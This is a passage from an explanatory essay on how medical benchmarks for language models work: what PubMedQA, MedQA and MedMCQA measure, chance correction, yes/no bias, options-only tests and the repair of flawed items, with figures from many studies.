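It is less useful for separating recall from reasoning. Thapa and colleagues say that scores fell more on reasoning-heavy questions, which is usually true in relative terms. MedReason lost 59% of its score on those questions and 49% on knowledge-heavy ones. But its reasoning score was lower to begin with, and in percentage points it lost slightly more on the knowledge-heavy questions (27 against 24). For most of the other models, the two losses differed by no more than three percentage points.

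The effect also varied with the wording. HuatuoGPT-o1 lost 15 points when the planted sentence began "I think the answer is" and less than 2 when it began "My initial hypothesis is", although the planted option also changed.

In the same study, Thapa and colleagues repeated a Llama model's training on medical questions, this time planting wrong answers in a quarter of the examples. The resulting model lost 5% of its score when tested with planted answers, compared with 19% for the earlier version. Without planted answers, its score on reasoning-heavy questions rose only from 47.1% to 48.2%, so the training made it better at resisting planted answers but not much better at answering the medical questions.

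### Training on textbooks or on patients

If recall questions and reasoning questions test different abilities, it should be possible to train one ability without the other. An experiment by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, can serve as a test of this. They trained several copies of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on the same amount of text. For each model, they trained one copy only on "didactic" material (textbook passages and questions about medical facts), another only on clinical material (exam vignettes and tasks built from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records), and others on mixtures of the two.

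They then tested the copies on ordinary benchmarks and on ClinicalBench, a new set of five tasks also built from MIMIC-III. In ClinicalBench, the model reads a patient's record up to a certain point in the hospital stay and predicts, for example, the main diagnosis or where the patient will go after discharge.

| Test | Qwen, textbook | Qwen, clinical | Llama, textbook | Llama, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
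| MedQA, Step 1 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| MedMCQA, no patient | 68.6 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| MedQA, Steps 2 and 3 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| MedMCQA, with a patient | 67.2 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| MedBullets | 46.1 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| ClinicalBench, main diagnosis | 76 | 83 | 55 | 72 |
| ClinicalBench, destination | 26 | 52 | 31 | 57 |

The multiple-choice results lean slightly in the expected direction. Textbook training was ahead by a point or less on the two recall tests. Clinical training was ahead by 3 to 4 points on MedMCQA questions involving a patient, but the MedQA and MedBullets results were less consistent. Differences this small on a few hundred questions could easily be due to chance. On PubMedQA, which Fan and colleagues count as a knowledge test, clinical training was ahead by almost 6 points in Qwen, while textbook training was ahead by almost 3 in Llama.

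The large differences are all in ClinicalBench, where the comparison isn't fair. The clinical training used records from the same database, cut off at stages of the hospital stay in the same way. Some of the clinically trained copies' advantage must come from familiarity with the records' format and the expected type of answer. The standard chat version of Qwen, without Fan's medical training, scored 43 on predicting the patient's destination, while the textbook-trained copy scored 26. The chat version is unlikely to have learned more about hospital discharge than a model trained on medical textbooks, so it was probably better at following the instructions.

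In a smaller but more revealing experiment in the same paper, Fan and colleagues took diseases that appeared in both kinds of training material and asked the Qwen copies to list the symptoms of a named disease and to name a disease from its symptoms. Each copy did better in the direction it had been trained on. The textbook copy was better at listing symptoms (64.7 against 57.7), and the clinical copy was better at naming the disease, both from typical symptoms (35.1 against 30.2) and from unusual ones (28.3 against 24.4).

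Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that clinical material teaches reasoning, but the model could be using recall in both cases. It can store a link from "wasting in the arm and stiffness in the leg" to ALS just as it stores a link from ALS to those signs, and practice in one direction doesn't necessarily strengthen the other. The experiment shows that textbook knowledge doesn't automatically become diagnostic skill, but it doesn't establish that this skill is inference.

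### More than two labels

Some researchers have replaced the two-way split with finer categories. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (2026) labels questions by hand as needing abduction, deduction or induction. Abduction finds the explanation that best fits the evidence, as when a doctor infers ALS from the signs. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and induction draws a general rule from cases. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) uses five levels, from recognising medical terms to handling a complex case as it changes. Finer labels describe a question better, but they still describe what it was meant to require, which may not be how a model answers it.

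Fan and colleagues rated each multiple-choice question separately for how much knowledge and how much reasoning it demands, rather than treating the two as opposites. This allows for questions that need a lot of both. The ALS vignette would be one of these, and labeling it as either recall or reasoning would leave out the other demand.

This scheme gives the best evidence that content labels reflect a real difference between questions. Textbook training raised Qwen's score by 11 to 12 points on questions that needed little reasoning, whether or not they needed much knowledge. It added only 4 points on questions that needed a lot of both reasoning and knowledge, and nothing on questions that needed reasoning but little knowledge. Clinical training added 9 points on the questions that needed both, but only 1.6 points on those that needed mainly reasoning. That gain seems to be a single question,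 since the scores are consistent with a group of 63 questions. Clinical training also raised scores on the low-reasoning questions by 10 to 13 points, about as much as textbook training did, so a model that improves on recall questions may have learned the facts from cases.

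## What does a yes/no question measure?

Sorting questions by content doesn't show how each format affects what is tested. One yes/no question can test recall while another tests reasoning, even though the format looks closest to pure recall because the question already contains the claim and the model replies with one word.

One item asks whether the 2025 report of GOLD, an international body that issues guidance on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), attributes 10–20% of COPD-like symptoms or impairment to workplace exposures. A test-taker has to have seen that figure to know the answer, because it can't be worked out from general knowledge about lungs. The other item, the PubMedQA question about statins and atrial fibrillation, comes with the study's abstract. A model can answer it knowing almost nothing about statins, but has to draw a conclusion from the text.

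### Answering from an abstract

To build PubMedQA, Jin and colleagues needed article titles that could be answered with yes, no or maybe. About half of the 2,173 they checked could not, including one with the wording "Productive or futile". Two people training as doctors then labelled 1,000 of the remaining questions. Both read the abstracts, but only one saw the conclusions. When their labels differed, they discussed the question and dropped it if they couldn't agree.

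Strictly speaking, the answer to most research questions is "maybe", because a drug that helps most patients won't help all of them. The annotators therefore labelled a question "yes" if the study found a significant difference between groups and "no" if it didn't. They kept "maybe" for papers in which the answer depends on conditions or differs between treatments. A doctor who answers "maybe" because a study is small would be marked wrong.

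The items also vary in how much inference they require. In the creators' sample of 200, 57.5% required a comparison between groups. But three-quarters of the abstracts also described the numbers in words, such as "significantly lower", and only 21% gave the numbers alone. Many items therefore require careful reading more than statistics.

The usual human score of 78.0% comes from the annotator who could not see the conclusions. Jin and colleagues call it a lower bound, since several annotators together tend to do better than one, but it is also biased upward because the same annotator helped settle the disputed labels. The annotator who could read the conclusions matched the final labels 90.4% of the time, so reducing the researchers' own answer to one word still produced disagreement on about one item in ten.

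In PubMedQA, 55.2% of the answers are "yes", 33.8% are "no" and 11.0% are "maybe". A program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%, and one that never answers "maybe" could still reach 89%. One system on the official leaderboard, built on GPT-3.5, had an accuracy of 79.6%, above the human's 78.0%. But on macro-F1, which gives the three answers equal weight, it scored 55.8 against the human's 72.2. A gap that large suggests it got almost none of the "maybe" items right. Only three of the leaderboard's 25 entries report macro-F1.

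### Why the PubMedQA score stopped rising

Nananukul and Kejriwal compare GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023 with the best score in their 2026 tests, 81.6%, a difference of two questions out of 500. The leaderboard lists higher scores from 2023, with 82.0% for GPT-4 using an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt and 81.8% for Med-PaLM 2, so the best score may not have risen at all. The same leaderboard lists GPT-4 at 75.2% in an earlier test, so better prompting seems to have raised the score more than three years of new models did.

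Models improved much on MedQA over the same years, so a general lack of progress can't explain the plateau. The labels explain part of it. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 42 PubMedQA items, and a recurring cause was whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One title is a question about whether an ultrasound assessment of the ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. All twelve models answered "yes", but the answer key has "maybe". If those 42 items are out of reach, the practical maximum is about 92%, close to the 90.4% scored by the annotator who had the conclusions. The best model is still ten points below that maximum. Similar disputes may account for some of the gap, and plain misreadings presumably account for some too.

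Medical knowledge also raises PubMedQA scores very little. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 77.8%, slightly above the far larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 76.0%. On MedQA, the same two models scored 67.5% and 94.4%. We would expect this if the abstract supplies the medical knowledge needed to answer. PubMedQA is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows any medicine, and averaging it with MedQA into a single "medical" score mixes two abilities.

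### Correcting for lucky guesses

Formats with fewer options reward guessing more, so raw scores in different formats aren't comparable. The usual remedy starts from a simple model of the test-taker, who knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. If a blind guess is right with probability *g*, the expected accuracy *p* is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

and solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected score:

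*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With this correction, guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 on yes/no questions, where *g* is 0.5, and 0.47 on questions with four options, where *g* is 0.25. The correction also doubles the sampling error of a yes/no score, because it divides by 0.5, so a yes/no test needs more questions to tell two models apart.

The choice of *g* matters when some answers are more common than others. On PubMedQA, a blind guess among three answers gives *g* = 1/3, which turns the best score of 81.6% into 0.72. If *g* is instead the accuracy of the program that always answers "yes", the same score becomes 0.59 and the human score becomes 0.51.

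A study of COPD guidance shows how much the correction can change. In *AI in respiratory care* (2026), Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues tested six models on 30 yes/no, 30 four-option multiple-choice and 30 open-ended questions, all drawn from the 2025 GOLD report. They asked each question once a day for seven days in December 2025, which gave 210 responses per model in each format.

| Model | Yes/no | Yes/no, corrected | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected | Open answers rated high quality |
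|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 98.1% | 0.96 | 96.2% | 0.95 | 80.5% |
| Grok | 97.6% | 0.95 | 91.4% | 0.89 | 88.6% |
| Manus | 96.7% | 0.93 | 94.3% | 0.92 | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 95.7% | 0.91 | 92.4% | 0.90 | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 0.88 | 91.0% | 0.88 | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 91.4% | 0.83 | 87.6% | 0.83 | 89.0% |

Every model scored higher on yes/no questions than on multiple choice. After correction, this advantage disappears for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek, and shrinks from 3.4 to 1.6 percentage points for all six models together. Grok keeps a clear advantage. However, the three formats used different questions, so the remaining advantage could mean that the yes/no questions were easier.

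Gemini 3 came last in both closed formats and first in the open one. Al-waqeerah and colleagues interpret this as a divide between retrieving facts and clinical reasoning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 30 questions. The models mostly repeat the same successes and failures when asked again the next day, and missing one question all week lowers a score by 3.3 points. Gemini trailed Kimi by 14 responses on the yes/no questions, which is equivalent to missing two questions all week. In the open format, it led Grok by one response out of 210.

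The open grades also measure something narrower than reasoning, namely how fully an answer follows the guideline. An answer was "high quality" if it followed the guideline fully, "moderate" if it gave the main recommendation but left out secondary details, and "low" if it missed or contradicted the recommendation. Only 18 of the 1,260 open answers were low, so most of the difference between models comes from omitted details. A model can therefore score higher by reciting more of the guideline, without inferring anything. One researcher graded all the answers, and a senior lung specialist on the team, who had also checked the answer key, agreed with every grade in a blinded sample of 90. Still, the reversal shows that a ranking from closed questions may not hold for written answers.

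### When a model prefers one word

The correction assumes that a guesser picks each answer equally often, but language models often don't. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models simple inferences, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Most models leaned towards "yes" or "no" regardless of which answer was correct. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on items where "yes" was right and its accuracy on items where "no" was right, and only nine of the 29 beat chance.

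People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts for the same bias and found the opposite in English. Rewording a neutral choice such as "valid or void" as a yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias seems to be towards the word itself. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. Neither experiment used medical questions, but together they show that models do not always lean towards "yes".

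*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) sorted the questions in seven datasets, including PubMedQA, by whether each model already had the relevant knowledge. The lean towards "no" was strongest where the model lacked that knowledge. A model that knows nothing about HLA-DR2 could therefore be marked correct on a recall question for answering that the gene variant is not linked to the ALS patient's illness. Supplying a relevant text or offering "I don't know" as an answer generally weakened the lean, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to strengthen it.

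*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a one-word reply combines the model's judgement of the claim, its preference for the word "yes" or "no", and its preference for whichever answer the prompt prints first. A tester can begin to separate these by asking each question in both directions and swapping the order of the printed answers.

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy on true and false statements separately. Suppose two models each judge 100 true and 100 false statements about which drugs are safe to combine. Model A gets 75 of each right. Model B accepts all the true statements and half of the false ones. Both have an accuracy of 75% and a chance-corrected score of 0.50, but model B approves 50 dangerous combinations and model A approves 25. If 80% of the statements were true, model B's accuracy would rise to 90% while model A's stayed at 75%.

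Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 1 gives a score that doesn't depend on the mix of "yes" and "no" items. Any model that ignores the question scores 0, whether it always says "yes" or answers at random. But models A and B both score 0.50, so this score can't replace the two separate figures. The yes/no column in the GOLD comparison combines both kinds of item, so a preference for "yes" or "no" could explain some of the differences there.

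### From multiple choice to true or false

Any multiple-choice item can become a set of yes/no items, one for each option. Someone who has worked out that the man in the vignette has ALS should answer yes to the SOD1 mutation and no to the other four options.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran this conversion on knowledge questions from MedMCQA and from MMLU, a general benchmark. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. These were the results on MedMCQA, without worked examples in the prompt.

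| Model | Accepted the right option | Rejected the wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.3% | 42.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 80.2% |

Llama 3 70B had picked the right option every time in the multiple-choice version, yet it failed to reject more than half of the wrong options in the yes/no version. Wang and colleagues conclude that models may choose the least incorrect option without regarding it as the only correct one. Multiple choice only requires a model to rank the options, while the yes/no version also requires it to decide how good an option must be to get a "yes".

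The low rejection rates have other possible causes. A model strongly biased towards "yes" could rank SOD1 well above SMN1 and still accept both. Some distractors are also partly true, because many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. A reasonable doctor might accept the second-best treatment when it appears alone, even though it is the wrong answer in a list that includes the best one.

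These models are now old, and later work complicates the pattern. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, posed the same non-medical reasoning problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. On short logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 67.7% of the time when the proposed answer was true and 97.0% when it was false. Human reviewers found that its reasoning was correct on only 68.3% of the false items.

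A model can correctly reject a false answer even when its own answer is also wrong. If it wrongly concludes that an apple is in the kitchen, it will still correctly deny that the apple is in the garden. To accept a true answer, it usually has to find that answer. So a model that works out its own solution should do better on false statements, while a model that judges whether a claim sounds plausible should do better on true ones. GPT-4o's logic results fit the first pattern, and the 2024 medical results fit the second. But a preference for "yes" or "no" could produce either pattern, so a tester has to measure that preference before interpreting the difference.

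Newer models do well on medical true/false questions, but the format isn't always the easiest. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (2026), a study of thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored 93.5% on true/false questions and 95.4% on questions with a single correct option. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 90.8% and 92.4%. Correcting for guessing lowers ChatGPT's true/false score to 87%.

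### Allowing "I do not know"

Multiple-choice questions can also test bare facts. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025) describes EBMQA, a set of 105,222 short multiple-choice questions that software generated from a database of linked medical findings. Every question includes the option "I do not know". The "numeric" questions ask for a quantity, such as how often a symptom occurs in a disease, and typically offer three ranges. The "semantic" questions ask which of several findings are most common in a disease. None of the questions describes a patient, so a model can't get one wrong by misreading a case.

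GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both early-2024 versions, still did poorly. On the semantic questions they answered, each got about 68% right. On the numeric ones, Claude got 61.3% and GPT-4 56.7%. Two doctors and four medical students also answered 100 of the numeric questions. When they had to guess instead of saying "I do not know", they averaged 78.2%, compared with 59.3% for Claude and 53.3% for GPT-4. Always choosing the most frequent answer would have scored 47%. On a scale where that baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the doctors and students scored 0.59, Claude 0.23 and GPT-4 0.12.

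Short questions can therefore be hard without requiring much reasoning. The numeric questions may not test pure recall in people, since a doctor who has never read the exact frequency of a symptom can estimate it from patients they have seen. Kahun, the company that owns the database, paid for the study and employs eleven of its fifteen authors. The study's comparison with people is also small.

The "I do not know" option also makes scores harder to compare, because each model's accuracy excludes the questions it didn't answer. Claude answered 64% of the numeric questions, while GPT-4 answered 96%. On the 13,867 questions that both answered, Claude's lead shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.7. Across medical fields, Avnat found no significant link between how often a model answered and how often it was right.

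## How can a model pick the right option without knowing the medicine?

Unlike a yes/no question, a multiple-choice item gives the model a set of wrong answers to compare with the right one. The comparison can be medical, such as ruling out a disease that doesn't fit the patient, or it can be based on how the options look side by side.

### Routes to the right letter

The most legitimate way is to eliminate wrong options. Some exams list numbered statements and ask which combination is correct. Suppose a question about ALS offers "1 and 2", "2 and 3", "3 and 5", "1, 3 and 4" and "2, 4 and 5", and statement 2 is that the disease causes numbness. A candidate who knows only that ALS usually spares sensation can rule out three options and guess between the other two.

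A model can also pick the odd one out. In the ALS vignette, the viral infection is the only option that isn't genetic, so a model using this rule would choose it and be wrong. Length can also be a cue, because question writers tend to add details to the right answer to make it defensible and leave the wrong ones short. If one option had read "an inherited mutation in SOD1 that damages nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord" and the others had been short, a model could have picked it without reading about the patient.

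Wording that an option shares with the stem can be a similar cue. SMN1 stands for "survival motor neuron 1". If the stem had mentioned motor neurons and the options had spelled out the genes' names, the overlap would have pointed to SMN1, which is wrong for this man but right for a child with spinal muscular atrophy. Such cues help a model only if question writers leave them in right answers more often than in wrong ones.

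A model can also infer the question from the answer options. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 mini only the four options from a MedQA item: a foot brace, surgery to fuse joints in the forefoot, surgery to release joints in the foot, and reassurance. The model inferred that the question was about telling clubfoot, which needs a brace, from metatarsus adductus, an inward-turning forefoot that usually corrects itself if it is flexible. It chose reassurance, which was correct because the patient in the question was a three-week-old boy with a flexible, inward-turning forefoot. The model needed knowledge of children's foot conditions to do this, but no information about the patient.

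### An organ that doesn't exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested how well models answer medical questions when they can't know the answers. A physician invented the Glianorex, a gland that responds to emotion, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then wrote four-option questions from the textbook passages in the style of the US licensing examination and translated them into French, producing 488 questions in each language. The researchers shuffled the options and gave the questions to 14 models that had never seen the textbooks.

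The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians answered 100 of the English questions and each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. Both had completed at least one step of the US examination in the previous five years. They said that the questions depended on invented terms and that they had resorted to guessing.

One question shows the kind of clues a good guesser could use. A 45-year-old man with mood swings and tremors works night shifts, exercises little, eats processed food and drinks alcohol. One option combines a food supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a strategy for his body clock and stress management. The others include surgery and a transplant of something called Neurexin. The combined option addresses the man's habits almost one by one, so it is the natural choice for someone who doesn't know what the Glianorex does.

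Griot and colleagues then tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without the question stems. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone. Asking it to reason step by step changed neither score by more than a point. The options alone therefore put it about 21 points above guessing, and the stems added another 24, even though they described an organ the model could not have studied. Some of those 24 points probably come from matches like the man's habits. Others may come from the invented names, which can hint at what a substance does. For example, a question about disturbed sleep involves a hormone called "Somnolabilin".

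Option length doesn't seem to explain the result. The options DeepSeek-V3 chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the ones it rejected. Griot and colleagues did not report whether the right options were longer than the wrong ones, but DeepSeek-V3 was right 70% of the time, so a large difference would probably have shown up in its choices.

In its written reasoning, the model sometimes made up facts, such as which scan is best for a disease that doesn't exist, and sometimes assumed that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like real ones. It also used exam technique, stating that highly specific answers are "often correct when other choices are generic".

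### Do questions written by language models give more away?

One objection is that language models wrote the questions. A model that turns a textbook passage into a question can take the right option from the passage but has to make up the other three, and these may be worded differently in ways that other models can detect. Griot and colleagues had two models write questions to guard against patterns specific to either one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, so it gained no advantage from answering questions it had written. The two models could still share patterns that are absent from questions written by experts.

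Griot and colleagues reply that leftover bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the physicians did so badly. This reply is weak. Cues in machine-written text could easily help models without helping doctors, so we would expect physicians to score low even if the objection were right. The physicians rated the questions at nearly 7 out of 7, but they were rating the quality of the English, not how tempting the wrong options were.

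Two other results suggest that ordinary medical benchmarks reward some of the same skills. Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation, though general ability could raise both scores. Meerkat, a version of the small model Mistral 7B trained on medical multiple-choice questions, scored about 62% on the English Glianorex questions, compared with about 57% for Mistral. Real medical questions can't teach a model about an imaginary gland, so any true gain must come from exam technique or better general skills. But a five-point difference on 488 questions could be chance, and Meerkat did slightly worse than Mistral in French.

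Questions from real exams are a better test of the objection.

### Hiding the stem of real exam questions

In an options-only test, the model must choose an answer without seeing the question stem. Cocchieri and colleagues ran this test on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, using three models that do very well on the full questions.

| Model | MedQA, full | MedQA, options only | MedMCQA, full | MedMCQA, options only | MMLU medical, full | MMLU medical, options only |
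|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 94.4% | 44.1% | 82.5% | 41.4% | 94.9% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 38.8% | 82.1% | 39.0% | 93.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 39.0% | 76.6% | 36.6% | 93.0% | 48.4% |

Every options-only score is well above the 25% expected from blind guessing. The fair baseline is a little higher, since always answering "A" would score 28% on the MedQA test questions and 32% on the MedMCQA ones. But a preference for certain letters explains little of the models' success. When the researchers moved every right answer to D, the rarest position, no score changed by much more than five points.

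Elimination doesn't seem to explain much either. Another version replaced the right option with "None of the provided options". A model that had been ruling out the three wrong options could have ruled them out again and chosen "none". Instead, the scores fell to between 1% and 19%, which suggests that something in the right option had led the models to pick it. But models also tend to avoid "none" when given the stem, so this evidence is only suggestive.

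Memorisation is harder to rule out. The prompt told the models that they had been trained on the dataset and should recall the answer, or guess if they couldn't. GPT-5 mini began its reasoning about the foot item by "recalling" a MedQA question with those options. It then assumed the patient was a baby with a flexible deformity. Both details matched the hidden patient description but neither appeared in the options, so they may have come from memory or a sensible guess.

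Other examples show that a model can answer correctly even when its reasoning has little to do with the question. One MedQA item describes a four-year-old boy whose legs become weak after an attack of bloody diarrhoea, and offers four laboratory findings as options. Given only the options and asked to name the three wrong ones, GPT-5 mini first considered viral meningitis and noted that three of the findings didn't fit it. It then recognised the fourth, raised protein with a normal cell count in the spinal fluid, as a sign of Guillain-Barré syndrome that often appears in MedQA. The boy's illness does fit Guillain-Barré, so the model had picked the right three findings to reject while considering the wrong disease. On a MedMCQA item about how quickly alginate (a dental impression material) sets, the same model recalled that a muscle relaxant lasts three to four minutes and chose "3-4 mins",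 which was correct. When models answered correctly from the options alone, they rarely stayed correct on every altered version of the item.

GPT-5 mini scores 44.1% on MedQA when it sees only the answer options. Corrected for guessing, that is 0.25, so the model can reach the answer to roughly a quarter of the questions without the patient description, by whatever route. It may still use the description on those questions when it is given, and its score of 94.4% on the full questions is far too high for the options alone to explain.

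### Is guessing the question a flaw or a skill?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model's success with the options alone, often treated as proof of a flawed test, should be judged by how the model succeeds. They ran 12 models on three general benchmarks, with and without the questions, and analysed the models' written reasoning. On ARC, a school science test, they sorted 180 samples by strategy. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for patterns and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these cues were linked to wrong answers.

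When a model saw only the answer options, guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. Some of the success with only the options therefore seems to come from skill at inferring a question and solving it.

A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, but this shows only that the reasoning and the choice are consistent. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. None of the guesses matched a question word for word, but a model could have paraphrased a question it remembered.

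In medicine, inferring the question also doesn't demonstrate the full skill a vignette is meant to test. A model that infers the foot question knows how clubfoot differs from metatarsus adductus, but it has not shown that it can tell which condition a child has from a description of the foot.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an automatic check. Three models are given only the options, and each chooses an answer and guesses the question. If the majority answer is right, a judge model compares the guessed question with the real one, and BenchMarker flags a shortcut if the guess is wrong. For example, choosing "soda can" over styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine because it is the only drink would count as a shortcut, but choosing it after inferring that the question is about recycling would not.

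On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models chose the right answer from the options alone on 83% of items, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. On MMLU it flagged 12%. The judge model agreed with human reviewers on 82% of items, compared with 64% for a program that never flags anything.

The rule can miss memorised items, because a model that has memorised an item can guess its question perfectly, and BenchMarker would then clear it. BenchMarker would probably clear the foot question even if GPT-5 mini had remembered it. It also searches the web for each item to catch such cases, but this search agreed with human reviewers only 71% of the time. Balepur and colleagues did not audit any medical benchmarks, so the share of medical items with true shortcuts is still unknown.

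### What happens when someone repairs an item

If a cue in the options gives the answer away, a model shown only the options should stop getting the answer right once the cue is removed. In one example from the 2025 study of test-taking strategies, an ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, which is wrong.

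Larger repairs often introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but BenchMarker also detected more items with several right answers (22%, up from 10%) and more with implausible distractors (17%, up from 7%). In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the right answer is "zero", but one of the new distractors is "does not change". Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to fix faulty TruthfulQA items, and each model introduced a new fault in more than half of them.

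In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired medical questions. They audited six collections of multiple-choice questions about medical images, including the clinical challenges in the medical journal *JAMA* and the image challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These collections also help answer the objection to the Glianorex experiment. A program trained to guess from the options scored 51.7% on the *JAMA* questions, where blind guessing gives 25%. The program had more help than an ordinary model, because it also received the name of the collection and measurements of the options. Still, questions from a leading medical journal clearly contain usable cues.

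Models without that training gained much less from the options. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 29.7% with the options alone and 54.0% with the question text added. Adding the image, which these questions are supposed to test, raised the average by less than nine points, to 62.6%.

For the repairs, GPT-5.4 edited the options to remove one kind of cue while keeping the right answer and the medical point of the question. Wang and colleagues then compared the scores of 17 model configurations before and after the edits.

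| Cue removed | Items | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The right option was the longest or most specific | 306 | −6.6 points |
| Distractors contained words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 points |
| Only the right option gave a location, direction or range | 101 | −4.8 points |

After the length repairs, models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, as expected if they had been rejecting distractors for looking too short or vague. But the edits may also have made those distractors more medically plausible, in which case part of the drop in accuracy reflects harder questions. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs medically valid, which rules out widespread damage to the questions but doesn't show whether the edited distractors became more plausible.

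Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 items, some of them repaired, into a new test with fewer shortcuts. Models scored 12.3% when given only the options and 5.2% when given the text without the image. Random guessing would score about 20% on questions like these, so removing cues can't fully explain these results. The selection must have favoured items whose text leads models to a wrong answer. Models scored only 26.6% even when given the complete items, including the images, and the researchers attributed 29 of the 70 errors they examined mainly to faults in the items or data. A low score on this test is therefore not reliable evidence of poor reasoning about images.

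### Changing the rules of an exam

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent guessing by changing the task. They gathered more than 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff, and tested 21 models. Where the options were combinations of numbered statements, the model had to list the true statements itself. Where one option was that two other answers were both correct, the researchers deleted it and asked the model to select every right answer. In a third group of questions, they replaced the right option with "None of the answers is correct".

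The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. Its score fell by 28 points in English and 31 in Polish.

Lasik and colleagues conclude that standard scores don't reliably reflect medical competence. The drop in scores makes the problem look larger than it is, because the new rules are also much stricter. Five statements can form 31 sets, so the chance of a lucky guess falls from one in five to one in 31. A single error also loses the whole mark. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). On the listed-statement questions in the final exam for medical graduates, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 84% to 63%, about what we would expect from a model with good but imperfect knowledge. The researchers did not run an options-only test, so we can't tell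 from the study how much of the original score came from cues.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain the drop. The researchers used a test to estimate what share of the exam questions a model had seen before. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was about 18% for the 2015 exams and between 13.5% and 18% for the 2026 exams. Meta released the model in 2024, before the 2026 exams, so most of the questions flagged as seen must be false alarms. The test also covers only the questions, so it can't show whether a model had learned the answer key.

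One small medical model, MediPhi, scored 58–61% on the altered Polish exam questions, where "None of the answers is correct" had replaced the right option, up from 30–42% on the originals. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to the model's strong tendency to choose that option. It was the right answer to every one of these altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

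## Do altered options tell memorisation from reasoning?

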